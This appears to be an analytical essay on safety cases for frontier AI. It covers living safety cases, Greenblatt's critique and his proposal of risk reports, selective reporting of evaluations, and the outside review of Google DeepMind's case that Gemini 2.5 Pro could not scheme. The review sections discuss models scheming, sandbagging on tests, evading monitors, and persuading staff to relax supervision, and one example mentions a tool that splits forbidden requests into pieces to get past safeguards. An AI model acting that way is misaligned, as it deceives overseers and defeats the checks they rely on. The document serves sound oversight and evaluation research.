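A safety case that was sound at release can become wrong as users find new tricks, other companies build tools around the model, and the developer gives it new abilities. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) argues more generally that traditional safety cases suit the period before a system enters service, may be obsolete soon after, and are slow to update by hand. A living safety case is one that its owners revise whenever the system, its use or the evidence changes. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a version that engineers connect to monitoring of the system in use.

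The connection works through indicators, which are measurements that would contradict a particular claim if they reached certain values. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use them. Authors can find the right indicators by challenging their own safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how Hawkins and Ryan Conmy raise challenges throughout a safety case, work out what evidence would support each one, and monitor the system for that evidence. Denney and colleagues use counts of events in service to revise the probabilities initially assumed in the safety case.

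The ransomware example, again with invented figures, shows how this could lead to a decision. Suppose the company estimated that about one novice a year would get working ransomware from its model, and the executive approved the release on condition that the rate stayed below two a year. The company treats its estimate as equivalent to one case observed over one year. If analysts confirm one real case in the first three months, the record becomes two cases in 1.25 years, or 1.6 a year, and the claim still holds. If they confirm two, it becomes three cases in 1.25 years, or 2.4 a year, which is over the limit.

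In the first three months the analysts confirm two cases, both involving novices. The monitoring system alerts the head of incident response, the owner of the safety case and the executive. The head of incident response switches off the feature that lets the model run code, a restriction the executive had agreed in advance. The owner marks the claim as unsupported, looks for the cause and finds that both novices had used a free program that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The program did not exist at the time of the original trial, so the trial is no longer good evidence. The company repeats the trial with the program, and four of the twenty volunteers succeed.

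The executive can now withdraw the model, restrict it to customers with verified identities, or keep it available with an untested filter. She restricts it, and the owner records in the case her reasons and the test the filter must pass before general access resumes. The safety case has changed what the company does, mainly because the executive chose the limit and the fallback before anyone knew what the analysts would find.

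In practice, analysts would miss some cases. If they caught only a third, the true rate would be three times the measured one. They would see almost nothing if the company had published the model's weights. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, says that most monitors report only whether the system has broken a limit, without quantifying confidence about the chance of failure. Engineers also have limited guidance on what to do with the results. The 2024 work on argument patterns says that the original research on dynamic safety cases did not explain how to define the monitors, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) identifies similar gaps in current methods.

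Counting incidents works for harms that are frequent and small enough to count. A safety case is meant to prevent disasters such as engineered pandemics, so a company can't wait for them to happen before revising its estimate of the risk. The indicators for rare disasters have to be precursors, such as an attempt that nearly succeeded or an assumption that has stopped being true. The chemical industry has been looking for such indicators, and Sujan and colleagues describe this as a continuing challenge. The duct rupture on Nimrod XV227 in 2004 was a clear precursor to the Nimrod accident, and ONR's inspectors now check that operators use such events to update their safety cases.

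### Where the principles conflict

A short case is harder to check. Sujan and colleagues found that in civil aviation a reader needs a good understanding of the aircraft's design and operation, which a safety case report can hardly provide on its own. Proportionality makes the problem worse, because arguing that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) takes space. Safety reports for chemical sites often run to several hundred pages for this reason. Sujan and colleagues doubt that companies would keep these reports up to date without pressure from a regulator.

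One way to shorten a safety case is to put the detail elsewhere. Lord Cullen thought it enough for a railway safety case to identify the methods used and where to find the details. Hawkins more systematically separates three kinds of argument that authors usually mix together. The risk argument contains only claims about what could cause harm and what prevents it. The confidence argument gives reasons for trusting the evidence, and the operational argument covers how people run the system. Labelled links connect the three. In the ransomware case, the volunteers' failure belongs in the risk argument, whether they were typical of criminals belongs in the confidence argument, and whether analysts read abuse reports promptly belongs in the operational argument. An executive can read the risk argument and open the others where she has doubts. This works well for people inside the company, but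 an outsider who receives only the short document, without the links, has less to check than before.

For the Nimrod, making safety cases home-grown meant taking the work away from the manufacturer and giving it to the people who flew the aircraft or regulated them. A frontier AI company is usually both manufacturer and operator, so writing its own case removes the consultants but keeps the manufacturer's interest in finding its own product safe, which was half of what went wrong with BAE Systems.

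The usual proposal is for insiders to write the safety case and someone independent to challenge it. Hawkins has the writers challenge it themselves as they write. In his example, they propose that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and divide the claim by hazard, such as too much insulin, too little, and infection. Before going further, they have to look for ways each step could be wrong, decide how to deal with them, and do it. An independent reviewer sees the case only later. This self-criticism finds mistakes that a late reviewer would miss, because the writers know more. But it cannot remove a motive that the writers share with their employer, so for severe risks the reviewer should probably come from outside the company.

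A safety case that changes every week gives nobody a stable text to approve. Under the ministry's distinction between a safety case and its report, an official can sign a dated report while the case itself continues to change. The approval then needs conditions under which it lapses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to identify the limits within which a plant must operate, and it allows operators to justify a temporary modification outside the normal rules. An AI developer could likewise let engineers correct a monitoring threshold on their own but require a new signature before the model gains internet access.

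Automation can leave the decision with that official. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a method for keeping safety cases for robots and autonomous systems up to date. The software that evaluates the safety case reports whether the case is still valid, but must not take control of the system.

Under any such scheme, people may divide a large change into small ones, each too minor to need a signature. The Nimrod's fatal combination of features developed in stages, none of which appeared to create a fire hazard. Somebody therefore has to review the whole case periodically, even when no warning has prompted a review. British nuclear licences already require such reviews.

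### Whether any of this makes systems safer

The evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and much of the criticism comes from people who support the method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated, call the empirical evidence weak. The main study they found, done for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. They consider reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes, and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy".

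They also think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives rather than ask whether safety cases work, because almost any safety work has some effect, if only by taking money from other safety work. They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards and the summary documents that aviation standards already require, by counting the safety incidents that software caused over five years. They suggest a more rigorous argument might do little for a conventional braking system but help with an aircraft that taxis itself. The study would be expensive and need access to real projects, and they are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

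Sujan and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the six industries. A review of the British rules that require safety cases for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Railway safety kept improving after safety cases were introduced, but it was already improving, and the government was privatising the railways at the same time. A study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand found that the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, though this is evidence about opinion more than about accidents.

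Passenger aircraft are the most awkward comparison for advocates of safety cases, because their makers do not have to produce safety cases for certification and their accident rate is extremely low. The Military Aviation Authority replies that commercial aviation does use safety arguments, with the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each making its own, and that this works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Both accounts suggest that an industry can do without a single overall safety case once it has decades of experience to turn into rules. Frontier AI has no such rules, which weakens the airline example as an argument against AI safety cases.

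There is even less evidence for the Nimrod reforms. The 2012 audit panel checked whether the ministry had done what it promised, and the regulator's later audits found that people still misunderstood safety cases. Neither measured whether fewer aircraft crashed, so although SHAPED is a sensible response to the faults of one period, nobody has shown that it saves lives.

Given this uncertainty, Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals use safety cases for the more modest purpose of exposing risks, rather than to prove that care is acceptably safe. Safety management is less developed in hospitals than in nuclear power or aviation, and the researchers feared that staff would treat a compulsory safety case as one more document for the regulator. If a ward's safety case listed nine uncontrolled hazards, it would fail to prove the ward safe, but managers would know what to work on.

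The suggestion suits frontier AI for much the same reason. Its methods of managing safety are new, and a developer that has to prove its model safe will be tempted to claim more than it knows. But even with an honest list, somebody must still decide whether nine uncontrolled hazards are too many. A company would also much rather show such a list to its engineers than to its customers.

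## The objection that safety cases mislead their authors and readers

Some critics think safety cases can do harm. Writing one may leave a company's researchers more confident in their model than the evidence warrants, and publishing one may win the company trust it has not earned. Either can happen without the other, since a team could knowingly mislead the public, or sincerely talk itself into a mistake in a document no outsider reads.

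Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, has raised this objection against frontier AI companies. In January 2025 he predicted that they would fail to make convincing safety cases for very capable systems and would build the systems anyway. Later that year, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he described how he thought this would affect the people writing the cases, and proposed risk reports instead.

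### Why Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead anyway

Greenblatt considers a demanding safety case, which would show that a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, stays below roughly 0.25% over the company's whole life. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a case for an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at virtually any job people do at a computer, if they build that system within four years.

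One obstacle is security. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without safeguards, so the company would have to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years.

The other is scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model would behave well too. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15% chance that every line of evidence turns out favourably, and says that even then he might put the chance of scheming at around 3%, twelve times his limit. Restrictions on the model would have to bring the risk down to that limit, and he sees perhaps a 40% chance that they could not cut it tenfold at a cost a competitive company could bear.

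He then argues that a company without a safety case would not wait for one, because the wait would last many years and rivals would overtake it. He even thinks that a relatively careful company often ought to carry on without one, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful companies. He therefore thinks researchers may be wasting effort on tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if they were bad.

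The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and Greenblatt himself says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. His conclusion also depends on how much the company would have to give up. A company unwilling to pause for five years might still delay a launch by five weeks, or sell a model only to customers whose identities it has verified. A safety case could affect those choices without showing anything close to 0.25%. Greenblatt therefore gives a good reason not to rely on safety cases to stop a company from building a dangerous system, but a weaker reason not to use them in deciding how to release one.

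### How authors convince themselves

Greenblatt adds in a later essay that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, meaning that their beliefs would become less accurate because they would spend their days arguing that a model is safe. He thinks this is worse at a company that would go ahead without a good case, since the document would then mainly serve to make the company look good. He also expects employees there to look less hard for evidence of danger.

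In the ransomware example, three volunteers came close to succeeding. A researcher trying to find out how dangerous the model is would want to know whether they would have succeeded with another ten hours. If her job was instead to finish the section on why the release is safe, she could truthfully write that all twenty volunteers failed and stop there. Within a week, she might well believe that the trial had gone smoothly.

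Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer, made much the same argument about other industries more than a decade earlier. She argued that people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have been asked to reach, and explain away the rest. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded. In Leveson's view, safety specialists add something by trying to show that the system is unsafe, and requiring them to demonstrate safety gives them the same goal as everyone else.

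Psychologists have plenty of evidence for confirmation bias in general. That evidence does not show how much a safety case adds to the bias, since researchers at an AI company would hope their model was safe whatever document they had to write.

The best evidence about how safety work can mislead the people doing it comes from accidents. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) distinguish finding out whether something is safe from demonstrating that it is. Regulators typically assume that work demonstrating safety would have revealed any danger. When that assumption is false, Rae and Alexander call the work "probatively blind", meaning that it gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems can justify. The term applies to a particular piece of work rather than to a method, so the same test can be informative in one company and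 probatively blind in another.

The batteries on the Boeing 787 are a clear example. Their manufacturer CT-scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanner's resolution had been too low to show the defects. A supplier had estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but the two failures came within the first 52,000 hours.

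In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lowered the pressure in a pipe to test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure rose again, which correctly showed that it was not. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", repeated the test on a smaller pipe where the pressure stayed low, and recorded a pass. The well blew out and eleven people died.

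The example closest to Greenblatt's worry is an Australian government programme to insulate homes. At a meeting in February 2009, industry representatives warned officials about untrained installers and about electrocution from foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety, even though the officials had already been warned about both. Four young installers died within a year, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples.

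Rae and Alexander chose four accidents in which investigators had already found that mistaken beliefs mattered, so their study cannot show how common the problem is. Their method would also be hard to use before an accident. They look for work that changed nobody's beliefs, but a good test of a safe system wouldn't change beliefs much either. For example, an accurate scanner would keep passing sound batteries. To tell a good test from an ineffective one in advance, someone has to ask what the scanner would have shown if a battery had been bad, and what the company would then have done.

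None of these accidents involved a British-style safety case. The people involved misled themselves with scans, pressure tests and a list of risks. This supports Leveson's claim that people see what they hope to see, but it also suggests that replacing the safety case with another document will not remove the problem.

Writing a safety case can sometimes correct its authors. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of catching it, while a million customers would set it off about ten times. A team that has to write down why the test result should hold for a million customers is more likely to notice this than a team that only runs the test. Anthropic's Sam Bowman reports a similar effect in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team had written detailed cases for imaginary future models,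 and he says that working on a real one changed its focus "quite dramatically". He is describing his own team, and a change of focus is different from discovering that the model is dangerous, but the team seems to have learned something it would not have learned by only gathering arguments for a conclusion it already held.

### What a reader can infer from a favourable case

An outsider sees only that a company has published a document concluding that its model is acceptably safe. How much more confident should that make her that the model is safe?

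Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a model is safe before she reads its safety case. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 models like this one, 800 would be safe and 200 unsafe. If companies publish favourable safety cases for 95% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones, 760 safe models and 180 unsafe ones will have favourable cases. Since 760 of these 940 models are safe, a favourable case should raise her confidence only to about 81%, even if the company spent months writing it.

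If only 20% of unsafe models got a favourable case, 40 unsafe models would have one instead of 180. Then 760 of the 800 models with favourable cases would be safe, so a favourable case should raise her confidence that a model is safe to 95%. She can also learn from the lack of a favourable case, as the last column of the table shows.

| Share of unsafe models that get a favourable case | Confidence after a favourable case | Confidence if there is none |
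|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |

Outsiders can learn from a safety case only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed to get one. If its authors could have written an equally impressive document about a dangerous model, the length and care of the safety case are no reason to trust it more.

The harm comes when the reader relies on the wrong row of the table. If she assumes that 20% of unsafe models get through when the true figure is 90%, she will be 95% confident that an approved model is safe when she should be 81% confident. She would expect about 47 of the 940 approved models to be dangerous, when 180 are. The company benefits from her mistake even if every sentence in its safety case is true. Officials, journalists and customers who make the same mistake will treat the release as a properly made decision and stop asking about it.

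Sociologists have described how such mistakes can last. Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that nobody could carry out, such as plans for cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea. Organisations write them anyway, and having a plan makes them look in control. Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued that audits reassure people partly just by taking place, and that auditors drift towards checking an organisation's systems of control because the work itself is harder to check. The auditors who chased paper trails on Britain's railways fit that description. An outsider can easily see that a safety case has a clear structure, many references and a senior signature, but a dangerous model's safety case could have all of these.

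A wary reader who ignored safety cases altogether would avoid false reassurance, but she would also give careful companies no credit for their care. If 90% of unsafe models get a favourable case, such a case raises a reader's confidence that the model is safe by the same one percentage point whether the company would have cancelled the release after a bad result or released the model anyway.

Twenty favourable safety cases in a row might mean that a company approves everything, or that it drops its dangerous models before anyone writes a case to publish. To tell which, a reader would need to know about releases that the company stopped, delayed or restricted, and companies rarely have a reason to announce those.

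### Reporting only the results that look good

A developer can make a favourable case for an unsafe model by choosing which results to report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish between tests of a model without safeguards, which estimate what it could do in the worst case, and tests with safeguards on, which estimate how much harm an adversary could do with the restricted model. They surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely published both. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model, while Anthropic had concentrated on tests of versions that seldom refuse, and Google on tests with safeguards.

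Evidence about what a model knows and evidence about whether it refuses dangerous requests can each mislead when presented alone. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe until somebody jailbreaks it or steals the weights. One that answers them all looks alarming, but Bowen and colleagues think it might still be safe to release if it doesn't know enough to help anyone do harm, although the developer should take its willingness to answer as a warning about the next, more capable model. If a model has dangerous knowledge and refuses reliably, they would let the developer offer it through its own servers but not publish the weights.

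Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass each of two independent tests, and that a company runs both but publishes only one that its model passed. An unsafe model has a 36% chance of passing at least one, and the published result should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 92%, less than the 95% that a single test chosen in advance would justify. If the company had to pass both tests and publish both results, a favourable case would justify 99% confidence. Real tests are seldom independent, because a dangerous model that gets past one may get past the other for the same reason, so a second test would usually add less.

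### Whether a risk report would mislead less

Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports. Each report would gather all the significant evidence about a company's current and near-future risks, including security incidents, model misbehavior, broken commitments, and interviews with employees about their concerns. Its authors would set out the strongest arguments on both sides, and could leave readers to judge how large the risk is. Outsiders with no financial interest in the company would check the report and comment publicly on whether the company's redactions had hidden important evidence. Ideally, these outsiders would write the report themselves, with the same access as an employee but without answering to the company's management.

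In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also gives the main argument against his proposal. A developer should have to show that its model is safe, and a risk report seems to excuse it from doing so. The evidence will probably be thin, and companies can avoid looking for more. If a safety case is required, the conclusion will then be that the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause, whereas if a risk report is required, the conclusion will be that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

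Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but he predicts that companies asked for safety cases will write bad ones, and that few people in power will take strong action because a safety case was poorly argued. He thinks evidence of actual danger might persuade them. This political prediction could easily hold in some countries and not in others. A British nuclear inspector who finds a safety case inadequate has legal powers to act, whereas most AI developers in early 2025 faced no regulator of that kind. A reader commenting on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly argued that the comparison looks quite different if somebody evaluates the safety cases and can stop the company's research when they have doubts.

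A risk report also has to meet the same standard as a safety case. If a company reports no alarming incidents, an outsider learns something only if a dangerous company would have had incidents and reported them. Greenblatt accepts that companies might play down their risks in either document. The Australian officials' risk register was supposed to be about what could go wrong, but the workshops behind it still lost the most important risks. The main advantages of Greenblatt's proposal are the outside reviewers and the access he wants for them, and a regulator could demand both for a safety case.

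The two proposals are closer than they first appear, because Greenblatt thinks developers should probably still try to write a safety case and publish it inside the risk report, along with criticism of it. They should also say so when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. This admission would be among the most informative things a company could publish, but companies have strong commercial reasons to delay it.

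### Whether starting earlier would solve the problem

Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases by blaming the way AI researchers have used them. They complain that frontier AI researchers mostly justify a finished model by testing it and finding nothing wrong, whereas safety engineers build up a safety case from the start of a project until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. Feakins and colleagues read Greenblatt as repeating, perhaps without knowing it, an old complaint among safety engineers about paper safety. They think a proper safety case would already collect the evidence about risk that he wants.

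In one proposed example, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, the developer records each step in the safety case as it happens. The developer traces the dangerous capability to technical material in the training data and finds that there is too much to remove it all. It therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, it also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects of the training, such as a model that flatters its users.

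This reply answers part of the objection well. A researcher who has to justify a finished model is defending hundreds of millions of dollars of work, so she has strong reasons to explain away a bad result. She could act on her doubts much more cheaply if she were choosing the training data. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established ways of managing risk. The charge is only slightly unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who presented safety cases as preparation for decisions to "train and deploy" but then concentrated on deployment.

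However, starting a safety case early does not address Greenblatt's main worry, that companies would go ahead without a good one, because it does not change what a company does when its argument fails. The Nimrod safety case was late, but it also went wrong because each organisation could leave the checking to another, which can happen at any stage. AI developers also have less scope than engine designers to build safety in from the start, since they discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Outsiders reading the finished document usually cannot tell whether its arguments guided the training or were added the month before launch.

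Feakins and colleagues also reject the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, though it might have helped. It is a natural answer to Leveson because it gives somebody the job of showing that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and others have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But that was Haddon-Cave's kind of risk case, and the ministry's decision about it is weak evidence of whether an opposing case would work.

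Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they answer Bowen and colleagues, who had used the ministry's 1997 standards to argue that safety cases are not enough. By their account, Bowen's team wrote that under those standards "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. The engineers call this a straw man, since the ministry keeps reassessing its equipment until it goes out of service and no safety-critical industry stops evaluating a product at release. They are right about the ministry, but Bowen's team also objected to what AI companies choose to publish, and a demanding standard in another industry doesn't help readers of a system card that gives only half the results.

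### What publication can expose

Publishing a safety case lets other people find its mistakes. Feakins and colleagues found one in a published template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The template included evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel attack, but did not explain why that evidence was enough. Bowen's team noticed that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" when the models were still refusing requests, which suggests that the tests may have understated what the models could do. If companies expect this scrutiny, it should become harder to publish a convincing case for a dangerous model, and the reader could move down a row or two in the table.

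Publishing a safety case can also commit a company to the conditions the case depends on. If one condition is that the model runs only on the company's own servers, outsiders will notice when the company publishes the weights. Greenblatt himself thinks that a company that wanted to commit to pausing could explain its policy publicly and ask its employees to hold it to this. No company had done so by early 2025, which he took at the time as some evidence that none would pause if pausing were very costly.

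Outside critics have only what the company gives them, so they will not see a test that it ran but did not disclose. Their criticism also tends to come after the launch. A company can rewrite its own policy, so a published promise binds it only if someone can enforce it.

Publishing a safety case may also make it harder for its authors to be frank about near misses, if journalists will read it. If a company keeps a franker version for its executives, outsiders need somebody they trust to compare it with the published one. Google DeepMind has tried letting outside reviewers examine its safety case on scheming.

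## Google DeepMind's published case on scheming and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes one of the first safety cases that a frontier company published. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's newest model, could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). They also released the evaluations behind the safety case for others to use.

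Eleven months later, outside researchers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They praised DeepMind's paper for being more explicit about its reasoning than most public justifications for deploying a model, but also found gaps that, in their view, made it inadequate to support a decision to deploy one.

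### The argument and the tests behind it

Phuong and colleagues allowed that Gemini 2.5 Pro might have bad goals and asked whether it could act on them by sabotaging code, research or decisions while working inside the company. They did not try to show that its goals are good, which would be much harder. Their argument has three steps.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. It would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could (stealth), and it would need a basic grasp of its own circumstances and how to use them (situational awareness).
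2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, whatever its goals.

For the first step, they relied on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If the company watches its AI at least as closely as its staff, a model would need the same rare skill to do either. For situational awareness, they cited what they called expert consensus.

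Sixteen tests support the second step. Five test stealth, including whether the model can hide something it was not supposed to do, get past an automatic monitor, or influence a person's decision unnoticed. The other eleven test situational awareness, and in most of them the model cannot finish a task until it detects that a setting on its computer is blocking it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro performed weakly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably show the awareness the other tests looked for. Models did better at influencing people, swaying human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The model card, Google's version of a system card, cited the paper and reported that an experimental version from March 2025 had not reached the level that triggers an alert.

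Google DeepMind expected the paper's conclusion to hold for the model's "immediate successors" over the next four months. Google has since released several newer generations, so the results provide very little evidence about the models people use now. The paper is still useful as an example of how to argue that a model cannot scheme, and of what happens when outsiders check the argument.

### How the reviewers worked

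Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. Reviewers search the argument for "defeaters", specific reasons a step might be wrong. The case is complete only when no credible doubt could still change its conclusion, or when somebody has assessed and accepted the remaining risk.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months and set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson had recommended. They worked from the paper, the model card and the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before they began. The reviewers gave the company a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but they report no reply. They saw no hazard log and no description of how the company was using the model internally or who supervised it.

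### What they found

The main claim is much broader than the argument for it. In the diagram summarising the case, the authors claim the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers accidents and other harms that involve no scheming. In their abstract they say, more cautiously, that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. They never define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

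The safety case does not define the system or its setting either. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people depend on. The tests mostly examined the model alone, but an employee would use it with tools, stored memory and access permissions. The reviewers listed eleven components of the system, including the model itself and the people in charge. A model that fails to work out its circumstances in one short session might learn them from its instructions, or over weeks of work.

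The reviewers' most important objection is to the argument's first step. They point out that people have caused enormous damage under ordinary oversight without hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

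The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both examples were also accidents, so nobody was trying to hide anything, and a saboteur might have given himself away. Still, checks that missed an accidental fault in an update would probably have missed the same fault if someone had put it there on purpose. The CrowdStrike example therefore makes it hard to accept that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

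The conclusion depends heavily on this first step. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and, independently, 80% confident that it lacks the necessary awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, she can be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one of them. If either ability is enough alone, the model has to lack both, and her confidence falls to 64%. The reviewers think either might be enough, because a stealthy model with no awareness could find the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their supervision. They therefore recommend that the company show that the model lacks both.

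They also describe routes to severe harm that require neither ability. In one, a hurried security engineer gives a model broad access to fix a flaw, and the repair passes its tests but introduces a weakness that criminals later exploit. In another, employees hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to control them. These risks are serious, but they are outside an argument about scheming, and a narrower claim would have excluded them.

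Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support, and that two others, including the one on influencing people, are weak evidence against the company's claim. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to stealth or awareness, such as poor planning or tool use. The reviewers conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the specific skills tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities needed to scheme in practice.

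A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The authors acknowledged this but did nothing to rule it out. A model that recognised a test of situational awareness and failed on purpose would already have a good deal of awareness, so the test would be least reliable for the models it was meant to detect. Sandbagging was probably a modest worry for a model from early 2025, whose other failures suggest limited ability, but it becomes more serious as models improve.

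The reviewers' last objections would apply to almost any frontier developer today, and they say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any failing particular to Google DeepMind. They write that safety engineers typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also call testing alone insufficient. The reviewers would add evidence about the organisation, such as whether it controls changes to the model after testing and whether anyone has the authority to stop a deployment.

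After the review, the case still supports roughly the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested mostly on its own in early 2025, did not reliably display certain skills that would help it scheme. That is worth knowing, but an executive could not use it to decide whether the model should write code throughout Google.

### Whether the case informed a release

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the paper to approve a deployment, but they judged it as if the company had. They thought of fourteen purposes the paper might have served, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation. If the paper was meant only to demonstrate a method, criticizing it for leaving out a hazard log is unfair.

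Google DeepMind's scheming case looks more like a research demonstration. The company's rules called for a safety case once a model reached a critical level of capability, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman describes Anthropic's later report as the first from a frontier lab that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control, which implies that he did not count Google's. However, Google cited its scheming paper in the model card, and the tests may have informed the release even if the safety case did not.

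1. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. The authors published the case in May, too late to affect the launch unless executives had seen an earlier draft.
2. Employees wrote the case, and outsiders challenged it in public only in April 2026. The reviewers recommend that the organisation, and not named employees, should be the author of any case that supports a deployment. The organisation is responsible for the decision, and people find it awkward to criticise their colleagues.
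3. Better scores on the tests might have triggered an alert and a closer look. But the authors described their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", and the reviewers found no account of what later behaviour would make the case invalid.
4. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the people who approved the release relied on the case. The documents that the reviewers examined are ambiguous about this.
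5. Outsiders could check the argument and run the tests, which is more than most developers allow. They could not check how the company used or supervised the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted half a page on external evaluations in the 17-page model card. British lawmakers complained about the same lack of detail, according to Fortune (2025), and the company replied that it stood by its testing and reporting.

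Publication let outsiders improve the argument, though they had help from its authors. Google DeepMind's paper had already acknowledged ten of the twenty defeaters the reviewers list, but it had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers also noticed many of the main problems on first reading, before their structured analysis, and say they could have rejected the case early had they worked closely with the company. A few days of outside reading before a launch could therefore catch many problems, even if a company will not wait for a three-month review.

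It is harder to show that the review changed anything. Six days before the review appeared, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework and defined stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. The reviewers had recommended lowering the bar, and the company had been offered a draft of the review. But its own researchers had already raised several of the same doubts, so the change may have had nothing to do with the review. The company has also gone beyond the 2025 case, which covered only whether a model could pursue such goals. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* describes the company's tests of whether a model would do so when given an opportunity.

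### Safety cases under the company's current rules

Google DeepMind gave safety cases a formal role before the paper came out. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that models with critical capabilities would be generally released only if a corporate governance body reviewed and approved a safety case. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

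Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now distinguishes "critical" capability levels from lower "tracked" ones. The company requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

| What the model has reached | Before external release | Before internal use |
|---|---|---|
| No tracked or critical level | No safety case | No safety case |
| Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Assessment of remaining risk | The same assessment, for high-risk uses |
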